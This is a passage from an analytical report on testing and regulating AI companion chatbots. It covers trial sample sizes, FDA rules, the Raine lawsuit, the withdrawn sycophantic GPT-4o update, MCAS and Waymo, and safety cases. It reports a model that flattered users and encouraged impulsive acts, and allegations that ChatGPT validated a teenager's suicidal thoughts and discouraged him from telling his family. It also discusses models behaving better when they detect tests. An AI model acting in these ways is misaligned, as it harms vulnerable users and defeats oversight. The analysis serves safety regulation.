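In November 2026, Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

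This pattern can arise even if AI friendship has no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, and so do 230 of the other 800, which makes 330 users, or 33%. Of these users, 100 (30%) are lonely, compared with 100 (15%) of the 670 non-users. Loneliness is twice as common among users, but in this example it led people to the chatbot rather than resulting from it.

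A third factor could also cause both loneliness and AI use. In the Gallup survey, young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to lack friendships of any kind, and they might be both lonelier and more drawn to AI. The researchers wrote that they cannot determine from their findings which explanation is right. Surveying the same people repeatedly would show whether loneliness or AI use came first, but it would not rule out a third cause, such as a family breakdown that gradually leads to both.

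The survey is still useful to a regulator because it suggests that a company that tests an AI companion only on contented adults cannot plausibly claim to have tested it on the people who will use it.

### The size of trial that rare harm requires

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 teenagers comes to serious harm in a year, for example a hospital admission after self-harm, and that a new companion chatbot doubles this to 2 in 10,000. With ten million users, that means 1,000 more injured teenagers a year. Because some of the harm happens anyway, a trial has to compare two groups. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Each group then needs about

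*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

people. Here *p₁* is the rate of harm without the chatbot, *p₂* is the rate with it, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. In the example, the square brackets come to about 0.0003 and the bottom of the fraction is 0.0001², so *n* is about 235,000. Even in a trial that big, the researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

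| Rate of harm without the chatbot | Rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 | about 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | about 785,000 |

A trial with 981 participants would probably not record a single case at the rates in the last two rows.

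A real trial would need more people, because some participants drop out or don't follow instructions. Among those who finished the two-week ban in Zhao and colleagues' trial, 19% broke it, although participants earned $80 for keeping it. Keeping hundreds of thousands of teenagers away from every similar chatbot for a year would be harder. If a fifth of the comparison group used the new chatbot anyway, the number of participants needed would rise from 235,000 to about 390,000.

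Researchers can run a trial with fewer participants by recruiting people at higher risk. If 1 in 100 recently suicidal teenagers would normally come to serious harm during the trial, about 2,300 in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. However, these teenagers are also the people researchers can least easily justify exposing to an untested chatbot.

### Symptom scores, dependence and hours of use

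The worst outcomes are too rare to count in a trial, so most trials measure something more common that is thought to be correlated with them. A symptom questionnaire, for example, gives every participant a score, so everyone contributes data, not just the few who come to harm. About 175 people in each group are enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

The average result of a trial can hide harm to the people a regulator most wants to protect. Suppose a chatbot leaves 99% of its users better off by 0.05 standard deviations and 1% worse off by three. The average outcome improves slightly, so the company can truthfully report a benefit. Companies should therefore also report how many participants became much worse, though this number will be very uncertain in a small trial.

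Small trials can also easily miss harm. If a trial with 100 people in each group measures no difference in loneliness, the 95% confidence interval still runs from an improvement of about 0.28 standard deviations to a worsening of the same size. That worsening would be larger than the effect Zhao and colleagues found. A law that accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety would reward companies for running trials too small to detect harm. A better rule would set the largest acceptable worsening and require a trial precise enough to rule it out. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 standard deviations either way would require about 770 people in each group.

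Dependence scores come closer to measuring what legislators worry about. The scale that Fang and colleagues used covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. But in their trial, personal conversations lowered dependence while raising loneliness. A regulator using loneliness as the main measure would favour different conversation topics from one using dependence, so someone has to decide which matters more before the results are known.

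Hours of use are easy to collect, and Adam's Law already limits them, but they are a poor measure of harm. Heavier users did worse in Fang and colleagues' trial, but in Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who used AI for more time each day gained no more from giving it up than lighter users. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, which suggests that routine may matter more than daily time. In therapy, long use can even be a good sign, since patients who abandon a treatment rarely benefit from it.

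### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

A chatbot faces stricter rules if its maker claims it treats an illness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines and medical devices before sale. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines a digital mental health device as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. As in EU law, the classification depends on the maker's stated purpose.

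*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page on the veisund app's website, explains that the FDA's wellness policy covers claims about managing stress but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. The same software could therefore need a clinical trial or not, depending on how it is described. *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the FDA does not regulate most available AI mental health tools.

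The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a dispute over this boundary at a meeting of the agency's outside advisers on 6 November 2025. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, whose app Ash helps people with stress and relationships, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots are low-risk and that existing safeguards are enough. Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research group NCHR, replied that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection is stronger, because marketing an app for stress does not keep suicidal people from using it. However, treating every friendly chatbot as a medical device would require trials of products that most people use harmlessly.

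The FDA asked its advisers to consider an imaginary product, a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to depressed adults who were not in therapy. The committee wanted:

- a stronger comparison than a waiting list
- participants who resemble real patients, with few exclusions
- measures of how well people function in daily life, as well as the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire
- the rate at which the chatbot misses dangerous situations
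- evaluation in steps, starting under clinicians' supervision

The committee would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression, and it wanted independent investigators to run long trials first. It thought the risks would be much greater if the chatbot also made the diagnosis. For children and adolescents, it called for large, well-controlled trials involving specialists, and it was very uncomfortable with any use without a clinician. These requirements are sensible, but the committee set no minimum number of participants, no duration and no acceptable rate of missed crises.

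By these standards, the Therabot trial is a beginning, since it used a waiting list as its comparison group and lasted only weeks. At the same meeting, Therabot's co-developer Nicholas Jacobson presented his results, and shortly afterwards Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that no high-quality evidence shows generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Their positions are closer than they sound, because one randomised trial with 210 people is real evidence that a carefully built chatbot can help, but falls well short of what the advisers wanted before patients use one alone.

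The FDA has still not authorised any generative AI that treats or diagnoses a mental health condition. Moen counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI devices in September 2026, and none were for such a product. The agency has cleared other kinds of psychiatric software, including Motivista in July 2026. Motivista is not conversational AI, and it treats some symptoms of schizophrenia alongside a clinician's care.

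On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that proposed grading medical devices with generative AI by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need stricter controls than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot errors. Makers would test a product's competence on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

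None of this is binding yet. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the paper, which contains 26 questions, is neither draft nor final guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments. Separate guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments is on the FDA's agenda but has no date.

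The FDA is also testing the opposite of proof before release. Its TEMPO pilot, which began taking applications in January 2026, includes devices for depression and anxiety that patients use under a clinician's supervision. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes an FDA pilot that lets developers release medical AI to patients first and prove its safety later. Supervision makes this less reckless than it sounds.

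### Trials with minors and people in crisis

Researchers may ethically randomly assign people to treatments only if they don't know which is better. They cannot give a suicidal fifteen-year-old a chatbot they suspect will make him worse. But if they exclude such teenagers, the trial will leave out users like those whose deaths prompted the new laws. The advisers want few exclusions, which worsens this conflict.

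Therabot's developers protected trial participants by reading every message in near real time. A program flagged signs of crisis, and staff assessed the risk and stepped in when necessary. A trial with ill people needs some protection of this kind, but it means the results apply only to Therabot with clinicians watching. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that generative AI can be dangerous in a crisis without such oversight. A company with a million users could not read everything they write, so its product might be less safe after release than in the trial.

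Testing with adults first protects children from the earliest mistakes. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the committee that minors should not use autonomous AI therapy until trials had proved it safe and effective in adults. But a trial with adults can't replace one with adolescents. The committee wanted developers to design separately for each age group, because a chatbot that suits a forty-year-old may harm a fifteen-year-old.

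Studies also miss teenagers who hide their distress from their parents, because researchers normally need a parent's permission to enrol a minor and these teenagers will not ask for it. They may also be the most likely to confide in a chatbot.

Some trials are easier to justify because many teenagers already use chatbots. A company could randomly assign existing users to the current product or to a version with a stronger crisis response, with independent monitors who can stop the trial if either group does badly. Nobody would get a product that the researchers expected to be worse than the one they had. The trial could show that a safeguard helps, but not whether these teenagers would be better off without the chatbot.

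### Products that change faster than a trial runs

Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and published their results in March 2025. A month later OpenAI released its overly flattering update to the same model, which no one could have predicted from the March results. Zhao and colleagues finished their main experiment and follow-up in July 2026 and published in November. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

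Zuckerman told the FDA's committee that systems which change constantly are nearly impossible to evaluate. Jacobson proposed that developers keep testing their own products while the FDA audits their methods. Abrams objected that the agency too often approves products before looking for problems, and wanted it to examine changes in a model's behaviour before approval. Patricia Areán, a clinical trial specialist, suggested constraining or closely supervising the chatbot and running a separate trial for any new therapeutic strategy that emerges.

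A regulator could require the company to sell exactly the version it tested. This is normal for a medicine, but it would preserve every fault the company discovered during the trial. The FDA can approve some planned changes in advance, which helps with changes the maker can foresee.

Trials can also test features that carry over from one model to the next. Researchers could compare a companion chatbot that remembers past conversations with one that forgets them, or one that encourages users to see friends with one that doesn't. If a feature changed users' loneliness across several models, a regulator would have reason to expect the same effect in the next one, and testers could check for the feature after every update. The benchmarks in the FDA's proposal also need support from trials, because a high score can replace a new trial only if earlier trials have shown that people do better with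 chatbots that score well.

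## The record of systems released after safety checks

Certificates, laboratory tests and trials are used to predict how a product will behave once the public has it. For some products, those predictions can now be compared with what happened.

| System | Evidence before release | What happened | Assumption behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's MCAS | Safety analysis and simulator tests | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it at once. This failed. |
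| OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Automated tests, expert testers, a trial with a small share of users | OpenAI withdrew it within days | A model that users like is good for them. This failed. |
| GPT-4o in the Raine case | According to the family, a one-week review and single-question tests | A 16-year-old died, and the two sides dispute the cause | Safeguards that work in short exchanges also work in long ones. OpenAI accepts that they can weaken. |
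| AI medical devices in the US | Often, similarity to a device already on sale | Makers recalled 60 of 950 devices | A similar device will perform similarly. This has held for most devices so far. |
| Waymo's driverless cars | Simulation and millions of miles with a human ready to take over | Far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have | Supervised driving predicts driverless driving. This has held for injuries, but the data cannot yet settle it for deaths. |

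Famous failures are a poor guide to how often safety checks fail, because few people investigate a product that works. The recall figures are a better guide because they cover every AI device the FDA had authorised by a certain date.

### Boeing's MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilot corrected the movement but the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

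To get the aircraft certified, Boeing had to assess how dangerous a false activation of MCAS would be. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, describes the assessment. Boeing put pilots in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. It assumed, as Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed, that pilots would easily recognise the movement, correct it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", the second-lowest of four categories, and that rating determined how much protection the design needed.

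Boeing's simulator tests did not include the sensor fault that would cause a false activation. A sensor that wrongly reported a high angle would also make the captain's control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing left out these effects because it was studying how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault, killing 157 people. The pilots' responses differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

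The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. After several activations, the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing had assumed, but Boeing had wrongly relied on them to do so. The more detailed procedure that the FAA sent airlines nine days after the first crash did not make that response reliable. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the motor's cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the motor was apparently on again shortly before impact.

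The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, examined the aircraft's certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, it found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they knew too little about MCAS. In its review before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Engineers could correct both without assuming anything about pilots.

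Chatbot safeguards also depend on how people react. A laboratory test can confirm that a helpline number appears, much as Boeing confirmed that pilots could handle a moving stabiliser, but it does not reproduce the state of a user who may be panicking, drunk or upset after a recent quarrel. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots' reactions and then require manufacturers to use them. A regulator could likewise require chatbot companies to list what each safeguard assumes about users and provide evidence for those assumptions.

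### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new, sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of why the company's checks did not prevent this.

The update had passed four kinds of check:

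- automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and of chat performance and personality
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff, which the company informally calls "vibe checks"
- safety tests, some of which could block a release
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared their reactions with other users' reactions to the old one

The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. OpenAI released the model despite their concern because the other results were favourable.

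The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, not people who ask a chatbot to confirm that everyone is against them. The A/B test measured users' approval, and people often approve of flattery. Training had the same weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this reward and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

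Monitoring after release worked much better. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update had reached everyone, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few makers of physical products could undo a release that fast. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many were exposed within a few days. Sycophancy was also easy to notice. Two days of monitoring would not have revealed an update that made users slightly more isolated each month.

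OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. These changes help most with problems that somebody has already noticed. The sycophancy tests came after the failure, as new tests often do, and there may be no test for the next unexpected behaviour either. Giving testers' doubts more weight would cover a wider range of problems, but it is hard to write into law. A regulator could at least require a company to record such doubts and explain why it released the product anyway.

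### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, for whom California named Adam's Law, died by suicide at 16 on 11 April 2025. The withdrawn update was released two weeks later, so it had no part in his death, but his parents allege that the earlier GPT-4o did. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers Edelson PC, says that he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. It alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans.

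Some of the allegations concern the evidence OpenAI had before release. The lawyers say the company moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, one day before an announcement by Google, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also compare test results, which they attribute to a document OpenAI published with its later model GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

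The second test may also have contained harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. But OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025, the day the parents first sued, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If the lawyers' figures are right, the perfect score was accurate for single questions but a poor guide to how GPT-4o would respond to a teenager who, they allege, eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with it.

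Another allegation concerns a built-in mechanism that apparently worked. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. A single flagged message may be a false alarm, but a rise like that over four months is much stronger evidence of a crisis. If the claim is true, OpenAI had a detector but no adequate response connected to it, and a test of the detector's accuracy would not have exposed this problem.

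OpenAI said in a November 2025 court filing that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of the product, since its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*.

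The argument about misuse is weak as a claim about safety, whatever its legal merit. A company can easily foresee that some suicidal teenagers will ask about suicide, and a rule in the terms of use will not stop them. The argument about earlier risk factors is more serious, because nobody can observe what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. The more than 100 referrals are compatible with the family's account, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and say something dangerous in the next. California's SB 243 requires operators to count such referrals, but that count alone would have made ChatGPT's responses to Adam look successful.

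The case is still pending. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with about a dozen similar suits. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted a total of 13 cases, and the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. By December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him. According to Focal News, a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would free the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The eight state attorneys general who sued in October filed separately, though Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints.

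The coordinated proceeding also covers the exchange of evidence between the parties, so it may produce records of what OpenAI tested before May 2024. No law at the time required the company to show anyone those records, and even Adam's Law will not require companies to file their risk assessments.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had 182 recalls between them. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

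Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new study with patients. Lee and colleagues found that recalls mostly affected devices with no reported clinical validation. This suggests that testing with patients finds faults before release, but does not prove it, because makers may validate some kinds of device more often than others. Publicly traded companies also accounted for a disproportionate share of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units, so more people notice the faults.

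A recall rate of 6% does not measure how often devices harm patients. In medical device law, a recall can be a software correction that the maker installs while the hospital keeps using the device, and many faults hurt nobody. A device that has not been recalled may also be missing tumours without anyone having traced the missed diagnoses to it. Many faults appeared within months of ordinary use, so a somewhat longer or more realistic test might have caught some of them.

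Chatbots that don't count as medical devices have no similar record. OpenAI chose to publish an explanation when it withdrew its update. If a company corrected a similar fault quietly, researchers could not include it in their counts.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2020 it published its record from the Phoenix area, where its cars had driven 6.1 million miles with a trained person ready to take over and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counted 47 collisions or similar contacts, including those its simulations predicted would have happened if the person had not intervened. It expected none of them to cause severe injuries.

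Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but there were so few of these that the uncertainty range was wide, from about 39% to 99%. By September 2025, the company's own published data covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury.

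These are large differences, and they have persisted as the mileage grew and the service spread to new cities. The comparison still has limits:

- Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, though the crash reports and much of the data on human drivers are public.
- People do not report every minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report almost all of its own. The researchers adjusted for this with an estimate.
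- During this period Waymo's service ran mainly on city streets and hardly used motorways, so the results say little about high speeds.
- The miles come from many versions of the software, and the latest version could be better or worse than the average.

Insurance data avoid some of these problems, because claims depend on who was at fault rather than on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers would have produced.

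The data on deaths are much weaker. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in four chance of covering that distance without a death. The zero-failure formula also no longer applies to Waymo because of a crash in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the company would need about 435 million miles, instead of 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than that rate. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes rural roads and motorways.

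A low average injury rate can also hide a specific danger. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. Such behaviour would hardly affect that rate until a car hit a child. Regulators therefore need reports of near misses and broken traffic rules as well as crash statistics.

Waymo's early evidence predicted its later record fairly well. This was easier for driving because Waymo could run its cars on real streets with a person able to take over, it could count collisions, and official data existed on how human drivers perform. A chatbot company lacks most of these advantages, and harms such as a user becoming isolated don't appear in police reports.

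### Releasing a product in stages

Waymo used a staged release for its self-driving cars. It started with people at the wheel, then carried a limited group of passengers, and opened service one area at a time. In a staged release, the developer uses the evidence from each stage to decide whether to begin the next. This approach suits products for which evidence gathered before release is useful but weak.

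In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that applies the idea to medicine. An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What the physician does | What happens to a bad prescription |
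|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | The physician can stop it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already have used the treatment |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | The physician may never see it |

If the AI made a poor choice for 1 patient in 50, the physician would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one such choice among the first 100. If it did so for 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing one among the first 500 would be only about 39%. By the rule of three, even 500 faultless decisions rule out only error rates above about 0.6%. This uncertainty is acceptable in the pilot because the AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and a wrong cream rarely does lasting harm. Reviewing the same number of decisions would be far from enough for a chatbot that talks to suicidal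 teenagers.

Staged release also works only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a stage, but it measured users' approval, so its results encouraged the company to go ahead. The update then reached all users within two days. If OpenAI had given it to 1% of them for a week, about 5 million people would have used it instead of about 500 million, and the company might have noticed the same problem. OpenAI has since promised an optional "alpha" phase for some models, in which volunteers try them and give feedback before launch.

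Products also change after release, and the FDA can approve some changes in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer of an AI device describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and how it will deal with the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the manufacturer of the hospital's suicide-risk tool could plan to retrain it on each new hospital's records and release the new version only if it still flagged at least 80 of 100 patients who later attempted suicide.

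These plans reduce the delay that makes repeated approval unworkable, but they do not help with unforeseen effects. A plan for GPT-4o could have listed "use customer ratings in training" as a permitted change and required every test OpenAI had at the time. The sycophantic update would still have passed, unless the plan also required testing each combination of changes for new kinds of behaviour.

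Regulatory sandboxes are a third form of supervised release. A company tests a product for a limited time under an authority's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. This lets officials learn how the product works before they write detailed rules for it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it must still pay for any damage to other people. Sandbox results may look better than those from ordinary use, since companies volunteer for sandboxes and behave carefully while officials are watching.

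### Who bears the risk of the early stages?

All these arrangements use real people to test whether a product is safe. Critics object that early users bear the risk while later users and the company get most of the benefit. Drug trials have the same structure, but their participants know they are in a trial, agree to it, and have an ethics board that can object on their behalf. The people who received the GPT-4o update had none of these protections. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

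Supporters reply that somebody always has to be first. Releasing a product to everyone at once makes the whole public early users, with less supervision. Waiting until a product is certain to be safe also harms the people it would have helped. Waymo's passengers and the pedestrians around them faced a risk that the evidence available in 2020 could not rule out, and later injury figures suggest that the release spared many people a crash.

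This reply is convincing if the early group is small, knows what it is agreeing to, and has someone watching who can stop the trial. Staging protects people well against common, visible failures, but it mainly delays their exposure to rare ones, which may not become apparent while the group is still small. In a first stage with 10,000 users, nobody could distinguish a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 a year from the harm that happens anyway, and the company would expand the service without having detected a problem.

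Minors complicate the reply further because they cannot give full consent. A company could start with adults and then admit older teenagers under clinicians' supervision, but at each step it would be assuming that the next group resembles the previous one. A regulator would have to ask for evidence of that before each expansion, and could decide in advance which results would stop it.

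## Safety cases

A company that wants to open its companion chatbot to fourteen-year-olds may have laboratory scores, a trial with adults and a year of incident reports from an earlier version. Someone still has to explain why these results show that this product is safe enough for these users, and what would follow if one of the results turned out to be wrong. In aviation, nuclear power and several other industries, companies do this in a safety case.

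### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the chatbot recognises at least 97% of users in crisis". Evidence is a result or record relevant to the claim. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. For example, the evidence "we ran 30,000 test conversations and found no dangerous reply" supports a claim about real users only if the tests resembled real conversations and the graders could recognise a dangerous reply, so the company has to argue that both conditions hold.

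A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for instance if a red team gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. If the chatbot could tell it was being tested, the claim may still be true, but the tests are no longer good evidence for it.

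*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two more components: objectives, which define "safe enough", and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. It also recommends that reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each shape has a fixed meaning, which Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a software manual, summarises:

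- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim.
- A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how smaller goals support a larger one.
- A solution, drawn as a circle, points to a piece of evidence.
- Context gives definitions and conditions of use.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

In a Goal Structuring Notation diagram, arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, so a reader can trace the argument from the top goal to the test reports and assumptions it rests on. The third version of SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) added symbols for challenges, so diagrams can now show defeaters too.

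### A safety case for a companion chatbot

Here is the top of a small, invented safety case, with the shapes turned into words:

- Goal: version 4.2 of the chatbot is safe enough for users aged 13 to 17 who are thinking about suicide or planning it.
- Context: the users are in the United States, write in English and have the default settings for minors.
- Context: "safe enough" means that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these conversations contain a dangerous reply, that at least 95% of them include suitable help, and that the users are no worse off than they would be without the chatbot.
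- Assumption: the phone's operating system reports users' ages correctly.
- Strategy: argue separately about detection, response, long conversations, updates and the effect on users.

The strategy leads to five sub-claims, and the top goal needs all of them.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the chatbot recognises at least 97% of users in crisis | Conversations that clinicians labelled and the company has never seen | Teenagers use slang or hints that the collection lacks |
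| Response: it offers suitable help to at least 98% of the users it recognises, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations contain a dangerous reply | 30,000 simulated crisis conversations with no dangerous reply, plus clinicians' grading of the help offered | The model recognises the tests and behaves better in them |
| Long conversations: these figures still hold after months of nightly use | Simulated users who return over several weeks, and logs from an adult version | Simulated friendships are shorter and more alike than real ones |
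| Updates: every later version meets the same limits | An identifier for each version, repeated tests and a way to restore the previous version | The company changes the memory or a filter and does not count it as an update |
| Effect: teenagers who get this help are no worse off than they would be without the chatbot | A randomised trial and research on crisis support | The trial left out suicidal teenagers |

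Together, the figures for detection and response support the case, since 97% of 98% is just over 95%. If the company could show only 95% for each, about 90% of users in crisis would get suitable help and the case would fail.

Detection and response need separate evidence because a chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond harmfully, as Grok did in the tests by Liao and colleagues. The labelled conversations also have to include users who have begun to plan suicide. In the same tests, the three Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% once the user was planning suicide. The model that graded the conversations may account for some of that drop. Even so, a company that tested mainly on conversations about suicidal thoughts, without planning, could badly overstate its detection rate.

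*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, points out that real conversations will always vary more than simulations and in-house tests. This weakens the evidence on response and, even more, the evidence on long conversations, where the company has the fewest realistic tests. The company can reduce this doubt by adding test scenarios and studying its logs.

The weakest sub-claim is the one about the effect on users. A company can strengthen the other four with more laboratory work, but this one needs evidence about suicidal teenagers, whom researchers can rarely enrol in trials. A company may be tempted to delete the row and rewrite the top goal as "the chatbot's replies meet standards that clinicians wrote". That claim would be honest but narrower, and a reader who skipped the definitions might not notice the difference. Buhl and colleagues insist that a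 safety case be about outcomes, not the procedures a developer followed. If a regulator accepts a claim about conduct, it should record the link between conduct and harm as an assumption.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, and the sub-claims are independent of one another. Because the top goal needs all five, the assessor's confidence in the whole case is

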